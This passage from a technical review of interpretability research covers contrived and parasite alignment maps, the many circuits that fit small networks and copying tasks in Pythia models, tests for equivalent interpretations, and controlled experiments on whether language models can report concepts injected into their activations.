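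Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the theorem with an old dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, it is trivial to say that an object carries out a computation. Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept even unrestricted maps as a minimal definition of implementing an algorithm, because such a map lets a researcher control the network in the way the algorithm describes, but they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour.

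They illustrate the difference with the task of comparing two pairs. Suppose a system computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, computes the final answer from all four items in one step. It never compares the second pair on its own, but a map can recover that comparison from the two stored values. If the first pair matches and the final answer is yes, the second pair must match too. To set the second comparison to "different" in that case, the map changes the stored final answer to no. The system then behaves as the two-step algorithm implies, so it passes the test.

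Geiger and colleagues argue that an explanation should help to predict behaviour not yet observed. If a child uses the two-step algorithm to compare shapes and faces, and can also tell up from down, the child should be able to compare arrows. This prediction is sound only if arrows are processed through the same steps as shapes and faces. A map that picks out quantities the system itself uses gives reason to expect this, but a contrived map does not. Geiger and colleagues therefore favour restricting the map when the aim is explanation, and suggest that the right restriction may depend on the kind of system and task. Linear maps are a reasonable choice for language models, and they cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which variables found with such maps helped to predict how models handled changed versions of a task.

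They also point out that Sutter and colleagues had difficulty finding the contrived maps. That was the case for the algorithm that copies the first item, but on the indirect object task the search succeeded on untrained models of every size. We therefore can't rely on this difficulty to rule out contrived maps, and the argument for restricted maps depends mainly on how well those maps predict new cases.

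### Parasite features

Even some linear maps can match a network to an algorithm it does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a nonsense grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". A competent language model does not follow this rule. But it may have one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, and a linear map can join the two.

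If a linear map assigns one coordinate to the variable, swapping that coordinate changes the base's activations to

h′ = h(base) + ⟨r, h(source) − h(base)⟩ w.

Here r is the direction in which the map reads the variable, w is the direction in which the swap moves the activations, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. If the map is a rotation, r and w are the same. For other invertible linear maps, r and w can differ, as long as ⟨r, w⟩ = 1.

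Suppose the first of two activations is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and no later layer uses it. The second is −3 for both, and the model chooses a plural verb only if it is positive. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 2), swapping "the woman" into a run on "the man" gives

(−1, −3) + 2 × (1, 2) = (1, 1),

so the verb becomes plural. Swapping in another masculine subject changes nothing. Both results match the nonsense rule, although gender has no influence on the verb when the model runs normally. A rotation can cheat in the same way by choosing a direction between the two, but it moves the second activation by at most half the difference in the first. Here that would be from −3 to −2, and the verb would stay singular.

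Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. Their experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates, which adds only four parameters to the rotation. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, these maps let the subject's gender strongly affect the verb's number across layers. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

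The second experiment tested an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed in a benchmark of interpretability methods. When a person adds 27 and 64, the last digits sum to 11, so a 1 carries over to the tens. The researchers had suggested that Llama 3.1 8B might store a variable for this carry. If it does, replacing the variable's value with its value for 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to align this variable, although the model gets more than 99% of such sums right. The slightly more flexible map succeeded.

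The researchers then tested whether the same kind of map could use the carry to change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9. It succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps in every case. No sensible method of addition changes the total by 7 because of a carry, so the success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses the variable. Deleting the two coordinates the map had found reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs left it at about 99.1%. The small drop does not show whether the model uses the variable, because later layers can compensate for a deletion.

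A further check compares where the activations from ordinary inputs lie with how the output changes when a researcher moves them. For the real rule that plural subjects take plural verbs, activations from singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce the matching verb. For the gender rule and the carry, the two groups of activations lay side by side in a region where the output did not change, and the direction separating them was perpendicular to the direction that controlled the output.

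Testing on new inputs may not expose a parasite feature. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues made Llama's judgement of whether a sentence was positive or negative depend on whether its subject was food or entertainment. The map still worked on words absent from its training data, where a swap made the target judgement about 37 times as likely relative to the alternative. The false link between the two directions carries over to new words because both directions are real and apply to those words.

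These experiments show that a high IIA from a linear map is not enough by itself to show that a model has a given variable. They do not rule out a carry variable in Llama, since the model might store one non-linearly. They also do not overturn the Alpaca result, which used rotations and which *Parasite Features* did not re-examine.

### The dispute over subspace patching

In 2024, Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda had described a related problem, which they called an interpretability illusion. They studied subspace patching, which, like distributed alignment search, swaps only the part of an activation that lies along certain directions. In their example, one direction separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, and a second, dormant direction could change the output but does not vary on ordinary inputs. Patching along a direction between the two activates the dormant one, so the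 output changes as expected, but by a route that the network does not normally use.

Zhengxuan Wu, the first author of the Alpaca study, replied with several colleagues, including Atticus Geiger, who had also co-written the paper they were answering. They argued that a direction can be faithful even if part of it has no effect on the output. For example, a network might write the same result to two neurons and later read only one. The natural direction for that result includes both neurons, so patching along it changes the unused neuron as well as the one that matters. On this view, having an inactive part is not enough to make a direction an illusion.

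Sutter and colleagues treat the illusions as a special case of parasite features. Both directions in a parasite feature can be active. For example, the model may use gender to choose pronouns and number to choose verbs. The link between gender and number is false because they are unrelated in the task. This avoids the objection about unused neurons, but the researcher has to know which features are unrelated. That is easy for gender and verb number but harder for a carry, which is part of addition.

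### What a fair comparison of candidates needs

If one candidate gets a more flexible map than another, it may score higher because of the map. Researchers should give every candidate the same kind of map, limit on coordinates, layers and tokens to search, and number of attempts. Wu and colleagues largely did so. But the same map can still suit a true-or-false variable better than a midpoint, so each candidate also needs its own baseline.

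Untrained networks can provide a null distribution for each candidate's score. Repeating the full alignment search on them measures how much of the score the search can produce when the network has learned no algorithm. A random rotation leaves out the effect of searching. One alignment run on Alpaca took about an hour and a half on a single GPU, so running twenty untrained networks for each of the four candidates would take about 120 GPU hours for one layer and token position. With twenty networks per candidate, the lowest possible Monte Carlo p-value would be 1/21.

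Test inputs should differ from the training inputs in whatever the map could have memorised, such as the names in a sentence or the bounds on a price. Neither these inputs nor untrained networks will reliably expose a parasite feature, because it relies on directions that the trained network really has. A nonsense candidate can help, which for Alpaca might be an algorithm that outputs "yes" whenever the last digit of the price is even. If the search could align that algorithm as well as the left boundary candidate, an IIA of 0.90 would be little reason to believe that Alpaca compares the price with the lower bound.

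## XOR and token copying: how many explanations one network admits

Several explanations may fit the same network equally well even under strict tests, so flexible alignment maps are not the only cause. Evidence identifies an explanation if exactly one candidate fits the evidence best. When several tie, the explanation is not identifiable from that kind of evidence, and collecting more of it will not break the tie.

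### Three perfect circuits in a two-node system

The system of two copying nodes described earlier is a minimal example. With X as its input and Y as its output, it computes

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B.

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares the four possible circuits in this system. A researcher runs a circuit alone by setting the nodes outside it to 0.

| | Outputs on inputs 0 and 1 | Input 0, with A set to 1 | Input 0, with B set to 1 |
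|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

The usual test of faithfulness uses only ordinary inputs, and three of the four circuits pass it perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B and excludes the only circuit that describes the whole system. Other preferences that treat the two nodes alike cannot break the tie either, because swapping A and B leaves the system unchanged.

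Setting the nodes directly distinguishes the circuits. When the input is 0, setting A to 1 makes the system output 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0. Setting B to 1 refutes the circuit with only A in the same way. Both are interchange interventions because they give a node the value it has on the other input.

The paper turns this into a general definition. A researcher chooses a set of questions about the system, a set of candidate explanations and a measure of error D. Each candidate e then has an average error

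L(e) = average over questions q of D(system's answer to q, e's answer to q),

and the explanation is identifiable if a single candidate has the lowest L. With ordinary inputs as the only questions, L is 0 for three circuits. With the interventions added, it is 0 only for the circuit with both nodes. If some candidate answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect candidates, so nobody can make an explanation unique by asking less.

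In this system it was easy to see which interventions would help. In a large network, a redundant path may matter only on some inputs, and researchers do not know in advance how to expose it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this source of ties overdetermination, meaning that several paths are each sufficient for the behaviour. Resolving these ties requires more thorough interventions. Ties can also arise because the candidate explanations are too flexible, as with large probes, and the remedy then is to restrict the candidates.

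### Every explanation of a small XOR network

To find out how common such ties are, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) lists explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They searched for explanations in two ways. Starting from circuits, they ran every possible part of the network alone and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the labels agreed with the activations from layer to layer. Starting from algorithms, they took formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate results with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%.

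The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations. The second search covered only two formulas and found 159 perfect ways to place them in the network. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. By this definition, most of these explanations are incompatible.

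The number of labellings is so high partly because every neuron must be labelled true or false, even though its activation can take more than two values. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1 and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if everything above 0.3 counts as true, and AND if the threshold is 0.7. Both labels are consistent, and with several such neurons the choices multiply. But neither label describes this neuron well, since it counts how many inputs are 1.

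Other explanations on the list are nearly the same. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas and found four that fit, with 12 placements in total. One formula is "at least one, and not both" and another is "not (both or neither)". Their placements use the same neurons and differ only in whether a high activation counts as true or false. The other two formulas form a similar pair, with an unnecessary check that at least one input is 1. Merging the pairs leaves six placements, which differ mainly in which of two neurons stands for "at least one". These six still tie, but choosing among them is more like choosing between A and B than choosing among four algorithms.

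### What changes the number of explanations

Méloux and colleagues repeated the count on networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer, trained on various logic gates. As the networks grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the search skipped circuits containing more than about 70% of the network. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm.

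In networks with three neurons per layer, the number of explanations dropped significantly as the number of gates the network had to compute at once rose from one to four, then levelled off. A network that computes more gates has less spare capacity, so fewer of its parts can compute a gate alone. Training the networks to a lower error reduced the number of fitting algorithms only modestly. Even networks with random weights that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

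The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and examined its last few layers, which were small enough to search. They found 3,209 circuits there that reproduced the network's answers. Attaching any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits too.

A logic gate with two inputs is a permissive test, because a circuit has to get only four cases right. A language model's behaviour on thousands of prompts gives a wrong explanation many more chances to fail, and the results for several gates suggest that this helps. But the number of explanations also grows with network size, which suggests that a language model may admit more of them. Researchers have to study language models themselves to find out which effect is stronger.

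### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

Makou and colleagues did so with a copying task. Each sequence starts with five unrelated words and a target word, continues with ten other words and then repeats the first five, after which the model should predict the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training text, and added a control condition that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. For each condition, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, drawing new words each time, for a total of 75 circuits.

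The extraction program starts with the whole network and considers one edge at a time. It swaps the activation on that edge for one from a sequence where random words replace the repeated ones. If the output probabilities barely change, it deletes the edge. Every circuit found this way beat 100 random circuits with the same number of edges.

The circuits differed by word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared 38.5% of their combined edges, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The gap was small in every model, but its confidence interval always excluded zero. Circuits for rare words were also larger in the four biggest models. Someone who compared only the edges might conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

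A transfer test can check this, because edges that belong to a mechanism for rare words should help mainly with rare words. Makou and colleagues started with a core of edges that appeared in all five conditions. They then added edges from one band's circuit and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Model | Same band | Other bands | Random edges added instead |
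|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 12.2 | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 30.4 | 28.2 | 2.8 |
| Pythia-410m | 45.0 | 43.4 | 2.4 |
| Pythia-1b | 51.3 | 48.5 | 2.7 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 75.6 | 73.3 | 1.0 |

The gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the same band. Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as unique to one condition, but the gains equal the entire gap between the core and the full circuits, and the paper also reports that edges unique to one condition contribute almost nothing. The added edges therefore probably included many that several bands share, which we would expect to help all of those bands.

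Other results support the same conclusion more directly. Edges unique to one condition had 0% accuracy on their own, and only 1–2% of them recurred in all three extractions. The core, made up of edges found in all five conditions, reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Keeping the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. One would expect this if the network has several interchangeable routes and the program keeps a different selection of them each time.

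Whole circuits sometimes transferred better in one direction than the other. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits for common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. When they repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the difference reversed in four of the five models.

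### How large a difference the transfer test could miss

As a positive control for the transfer test, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads disrupted only copying and ablating MLPs disrupted only the memorised answers, so the two rules relied on different parts of the network.

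The same procedure clearly detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges, and circuits for different rules shared 21%, compared with the 14% expected from their sizes alone. Adding one rule's edges slightly lowered accuracy on the other, a transfer of about −6%. But attention and memorised tables are about as different as two mechanisms in a transformer can be, so this control provides little evidence about whether the procedure would detect a partial difference.

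For smaller differences, the researchers calculated the test's power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. Power reached 80% at a same-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The observed advantages were similar, at 1.6 to 2.9 points, and were statistically significant in every model.

Makou and colleagues consider them a by-product of the ablation method, because they disappeared when the researchers replaced activations with zeros. With zeros, however, the added edges raised accuracy in the three largest models by less than half a point on any band, which left almost no room for an advantage. With average activations, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, larger than before but too variable to be significant, so slight specialisation remains possible. The study could also have missed specialisation at particular positions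 in the sequence or among features inside a component, because its circuits consist of edges between whole components.

The researchers also swapped the models' internal states between sequences from different bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. The swaps replaced all the activations at the final word and worked best in late layers. By those layers the model has probably found the target, so a swap would carry the answer over regardless of how the model found it.

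Word frequency did affect the timing. The models settled on rare words later, after 78–90% of their layers, compared with 61–72% for common words. The extracted circuits had the same delay.

### Coarse evaluation

The redundancy in these circuits is easy to overlook because many studies evaluate circuits by whole components rather than individual edges. If a circuit contains at least one edge from an attention head, such an evaluation restores every connection leaving that head. For example, if a head has 200 outgoing edges and the circuit includes two, the other 198 also carry information during the evaluation, although they are not part of the circuit.

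In the largest Pythia model, the core was 12% accurate with only its own edges and about 97% accurate with all the connections from its components, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. The coarser evaluation, which keeps all those connections, can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect, hiding both its gaps and its differences from other circuits.

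Agreement between circuits is also easy to overestimate. In models above 70 million parameters, Makou and colleagues found that pairs of copying circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples, while Mahale's circuits for indirect objects were functionally uncorrelated. But only Mahale corrected for chance agreement. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. The copying circuits perform the task about equally well, but these figures do not show that they fail on the same examples.

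### Many subsets of one sum

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same behaviour, assuming that each edge contributes roughly additively to the output and that the right answer wins by some margin. The number of possible subsets of edges grows so quickly with the number of edges that different subsets will have nearly the same total contribution. If their totals differ by less than the margin, they give the same answers.

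Suppose ten edges each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and the model gives that answer if the score is at least 5. Any five edges are then enough, so there are 252 minimal circuits, and some pairs of them share no edges. The model uses all ten edges, so someone who reports one of these circuits has found a sufficient part of the mechanism but left out half of it.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a similar pattern among neurons in three language models with one to two billion parameters. The models answered questions that needed two steps, such as one where they must identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before they can reach the answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. The model then preferred the intermediate answer,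 such as "Simba", on 28 of 32 questions. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. For the *Lion King* question, between four and eight neurons were enough, depending on the model. For some questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. Among the questions where the full group changed the answer, this was true of 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

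The neurons' effects were roughly additive, which suggests that the separate subsets are parts of one sum. If so, such subsets should be more common when the model only slightly prefers the right answer, since fewer neurons are needed to overturn it. Yavuz found them in 13 of 15 cases with a slight preference and 4 of 13 with a stronger one, though he chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. Activations from unrelated questions also substantially weakened the right answer, so the neurons' role is less specific than the change from "Scar" to "Simba" suggests.

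### Rivals and partial descriptions

Whether two explanations conflict depends on how much each one claims. In the two-node system, A and B are each enough to produce the output, so explanations that claim only this are both true. The claims that only A matters and that only B matters do conflict, and both are false. Many circuit papers move from the first kind of claim to the second when they call the circuit they found *the* circuit for a task.

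Looking for a prediction on which two explanations differ can show whether they really conflict. The Clock and Pizza algorithms are rivals because they imply different signal strengths for numbers on opposite sides of a circle. Two copying circuits with different edges need not be rivals if both rely on the same steps and work on the same words. Wu and colleagues found that different sentence templates activate different circuits, and concluded that language models use redundant algorithms. The copying study suggests that different edges are not enough to support that conclusion, and that each circuit should first be tested on the other templates.

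Makou and colleagues consider three possible reasons for differences between circuits. The extraction program may be unstable, several minimal circuits may describe the same computation, or the model may contain independent mechanisms that can replace one another. Their results support the first two but cannot establish the third. Testing the third would require ablating several circuits separately and together. If the model still copies well when either of two circuits is ablated but fails when both are, the circuits are independent alternatives, like A and B.

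Some differences between explanations of a network may have no experimental consequences. If two explanations agree on every possible intervention, no test can distinguish them, and it is unclear what it would mean for only one to be right. Méloux and colleagues compare such explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same measurements.

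### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One pragmatic reply is that an explanation only needs to predict or control the network's behaviour, so it does not matter if other explanations do this equally well. Someone who wants to know whether a model will copy a word correctly can use any of several circuits that predict this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely accepts this view. It holds that no single explanation of a network is correct regardless of purpose, but that once the researcher has fixed the questions, the candidate explanations and the measure of error, there is an objective answer to which candidate fits best.

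This reply is weaker when the purpose is to change the network. An engineer who wants to stop the two-node system from ever outputting 1, and who knows only the circuit with A, will disable A and find that nothing changes, even though the circuit predicted every ordinary output perfectly. A useful explanation must therefore also predict the effects of the interventions someone plans to make, and fewer explanations may be equally good by that standard.

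Researchers who want a unique explanation often appeal to simplicity. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, and ask whether anyone should reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one more node. They suggest stricter criteria, such as accounting for every state of the network and giving a causal reason for leaving a component out. If several explanations still fit, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. For the two-node system under the ordinary test, researchers would report that either path suffices and that the data are consistent with both.

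### When two interpretations are equivalent

Counting explanations requires a rule for when two of them are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They use this definition to test whether two networks share an algorithm without first identifying it.

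Their method makes variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. It then checks whether a variant's activations are closer to those of another variant of the same network or to those of a variant of the other network, where "close" means that a linear map can turn one set into the other. If the two networks share an algorithm, each outcome should be equally likely. With q as the share of comparisons in which the variant from the same network is closer, the score, called congruity, is

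congruity = 1 − |2q − 1|.

It is 1 when q is one half and 0 when variants of the same network are always closer.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count to find duplicates, and built 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score can therefore reflect degrees of similarity, which is useful when researchers disagree about how much detail belongs to an algorithm, as they do over the Clock and Pizza.

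Sun and Toneva then applied the method to indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit and that Pythia models of different sizes share another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in the same family also have similar architecture and training data, which could make their activations alike whatever algorithm they use. Another result adds to this concern: congruity between GPT-2 predicting the next word and GPT-2 naming parts of speech was 0.48, far higher than between GPT-2 and Pythia on the same task. A stricter test would compare networks that have the same architecture and training data but use different algorithms.

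The method also depends on knowing which components are outside the circuit. If a researcher identified only A as the circuit in the two-node system, the method would treat any change to B as harmless. Setting B to 1 would produce a "variant" that outputs 1 on every input.

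## Language models' reports on internal states, and the simpler explanations of them

A language model can answer questions about its own activations in plain English, and researchers can train a second model to describe them. Either method would produce an explanation much faster than searching for circuits or alignment maps. But language models learn from text in which people often describe their thoughts, so a model can produce a convincing report whether or not the report depends on what happened inside it.

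### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, checked such reports against internal states that he had created himself. Anthropic first published the paper in October 2025. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded a Claude model's activations h at one layer, just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words:

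v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h(other words).

He then added the vector, multiplied by a strength α, to the residual stream at the same layer:

h′ = h + αv.

If the activations are (5, 2) for "bread" and (1, 2) on average, the vector is their difference, (4, 0), and a strength of 2 adds (8, 0).

Researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued through the answer. A trial counted as a success if the answer was coherent, claimed a detection, and only then named the injected concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model. None of the released Claude models claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection.

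Those trials show that the models do not answer yes by default. The injection could still cause the yes answers in some uninteresting way, so Lindsey added other controls for Opus 4.1.

| Simpler explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The injection pushes every answer towards yes | Unrelated questions whose normal answer is no | No increase in yes answers |
| The model infers the concept from its own output | Count only claims made before the concept appears | About 20% success |
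| Claiming a detection is an easy way to bring up the concept | Invite the model to discuss any concept if it detects nothing | 18% success in 50 trials |
| Any disturbance produces a claim | Random vectors | 9 claims in 100 trials, at about four times the usual strength |

### A push towards "yes"

Unrelated questions can hide a push towards yes if their normal answer is very certain. Suppose "no" leads "yes" by 2 logits on the injection question and by 10 on the question of whether humans can breathe underwater. An injection that adds 3 to "yes" everywhere will change the first answer and not the second. A stricter control compares the size of the push on the two questions:

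shift = (yes logit − no logit, with injection) − (yes logit − no logit, without injection).

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the shift on factual questions with the shift on the injection question in Llama 3.1 8B and found that they matched. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) had also concluded that a general shift towards answering yes entirely explained the apparent detections.

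This does not hold for larger models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen claimed a detection in 54% of its usable answers and Llama in 32%. There were no false alarms in 30 trials on Qwen and 50 on Llama. However, a model with a true false alarm rate of 5% would still produce none in 30 trials about a fifth of the time. On unrelated questions, injections mostly shifted both models towards answering no. On the injection question, they often raised the ratio of yes to no in the middle layers by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even when the final answer was no.

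Other controls kept the format of the injection question and changed its subject. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that a researcher might give it the feeling of having hands, or that Donald Trump might be injecting thoughts into a cow, and asked whether this was happening. With an injection at layer 30 and a strength of 6, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time about the hands and 16% about the cow. They also asked the injected model whether a different model, shown in a transcript, had received an injection. For injections at many layers, it said yes about as often as it did for itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on the layers where it said yes clearly more often for itself. Part of the 54% probably arises because the injection makes Qwen more likely to answer yes to questions of this kind, but these controls do not account for all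 of it.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested the same explanation by reversing vectors. If detection depended on a single direction that favours answering yes, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger it. For 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B detected fairly often, the researchers injected the difference between the two concepts' vectors, with either a positive or a negative sign. Both signs triggered a detection in 23% of the pairs.

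### The concept leaking into the answer

Injecting the concept "bread" into a model makes it more likely to write the word "bread". Once the model has written "Yes, the thought is about", it may therefore add "bread" without having identified the concept. Requiring the model to say that it detects a thought before it names the concept excludes cases where it reads the concept in its own output, but it can still produce the right name only because the injection made that word more likely.

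Lederman and Mahowald found several signs that it usually is. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen claimed a detection about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was in the later layers. Wrong names appeared about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones appeared after an average of 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Of 4,733 wrong names, 75% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald argue that wrong guesses would resemble the injected concept if the model had access to its content. However, their grading instructions counted related words as correct, so "food" for "hamburger" would not have been counted as wrong. The preference for "apple" is still better evidence of a default guess than of a guess close to the injected concept.

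*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that a model's reports can carry information about which concept was injected, as well as whether an injection occurred. The experimenters injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model reported 0.3% of injections by default and 39.9% after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. With nine possible concepts, perfect identification would convey log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The model's answers conveyed 0.61 bits by default and 1.05 with the document. Pure noise could not produce this result, but a leak from the injection could. Lederman and Mahowald point out that the earlier injection may still make the concept more likely later, because the model keeps activations from earlier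 tokens.

### Sensitivity to any disturbance

Lindsey's results with random vectors count against a detector that responds only to the size of a disturbance, because random vectors had to be larger than concept vectors and still produced fewer claims of detection. The difference in claims is larger than the reported rates of 20% and 9% suggest, because the 20% counts only trials in which the model also named the concept correctly, while the 9% counts any claim. But reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at a suitable strength, and the names the model then gave, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no clear pattern. Random vectors are also an ambiguous control, because a model that could monitor its activations ought to report random disturbances too, so a low rate doesn't prove introspection.

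In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested a case where the two explanations make different predictions. Their "gaslight" prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. A detector of unusual states should respond to both the prompt and an injection, while a model with access to the source of the disturbance should tell them apart. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they also often labelled the gaslight trials as injections. A prompt about an obsession is arguably a planted thought, so Singh and colleagues then offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer. Llama was near chance and chose "injection" too often. Qwen mostly chose "no intervention", which is little evidence of what its earlier claims had tracked. Gemma 3 27B also failed.

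Detecting an injection takes very little computation. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed one of nine numbered sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one it was, so a preference for saying yes could not help the model answer correctly. They also trained a linear probe to identify the disturbed sentence from the activations at the last token.

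| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 37.2% | Not reported |
| 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing gives 11.1% accuracy, and a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 11.3% on the random network. The architecture alone therefore carries some of the signal forward. Later training mainly taught the model to report what a probe could already find. The model's accuracy still fell to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0. They do not conclude that the model uses the same signal as the probe.

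*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a circuit in Gemma that would behave like a disturbance detector. Features shortly after the injected layer respond more strongly to larger disturbances in many different directions, and suppress later features that produce a default "no". The base model lacks this circuit and reported detections about as often without injections (42%) as with them. The default "no" also hides many detections in the finished model. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised detections from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

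These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Both sides accept that some models respond to a disturbance in their activations, but they disagree about whether that is introspection. Lederman and Mahowald think it is, and compare it to a theory of human introspection in which people notice that something is unusual and then make up the details. Singh and colleagues say introspection requires the model to represent its own state. They note that a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size would be right just as often. Training a model to report injections does not settle the disagreement, because it may only add such a rule. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), for example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained this way correctly named a concept that had not been injected during training.

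Another of Lindsey's experiments is harder to explain by a general signal that something is unusual. He put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's side of the conversation, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. Opus 4.1 did so less often when he injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the word appeared. Injecting vectors for unrelated words did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the word. The answer depended on both the content and the timing of the earlier activations. A simpler explanation is that the injection may have made "bread" seem to fit the context, much as an earlier mention of baking would. The model would then be using its earlier activations to judge the word, without representing them as its own intentions.

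### Describing another model's activations

When a second model describes the activations, the question of what counts as introspection doesn't arise, but there are two new alternative explanations for its correct answers. The describer may reconstruct the input text from the activations and answer from that, or it may rely on facts from its own training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined two methods. Patchscopes inserts a target model's activation into the describer while it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the describer to answer questions about activations.

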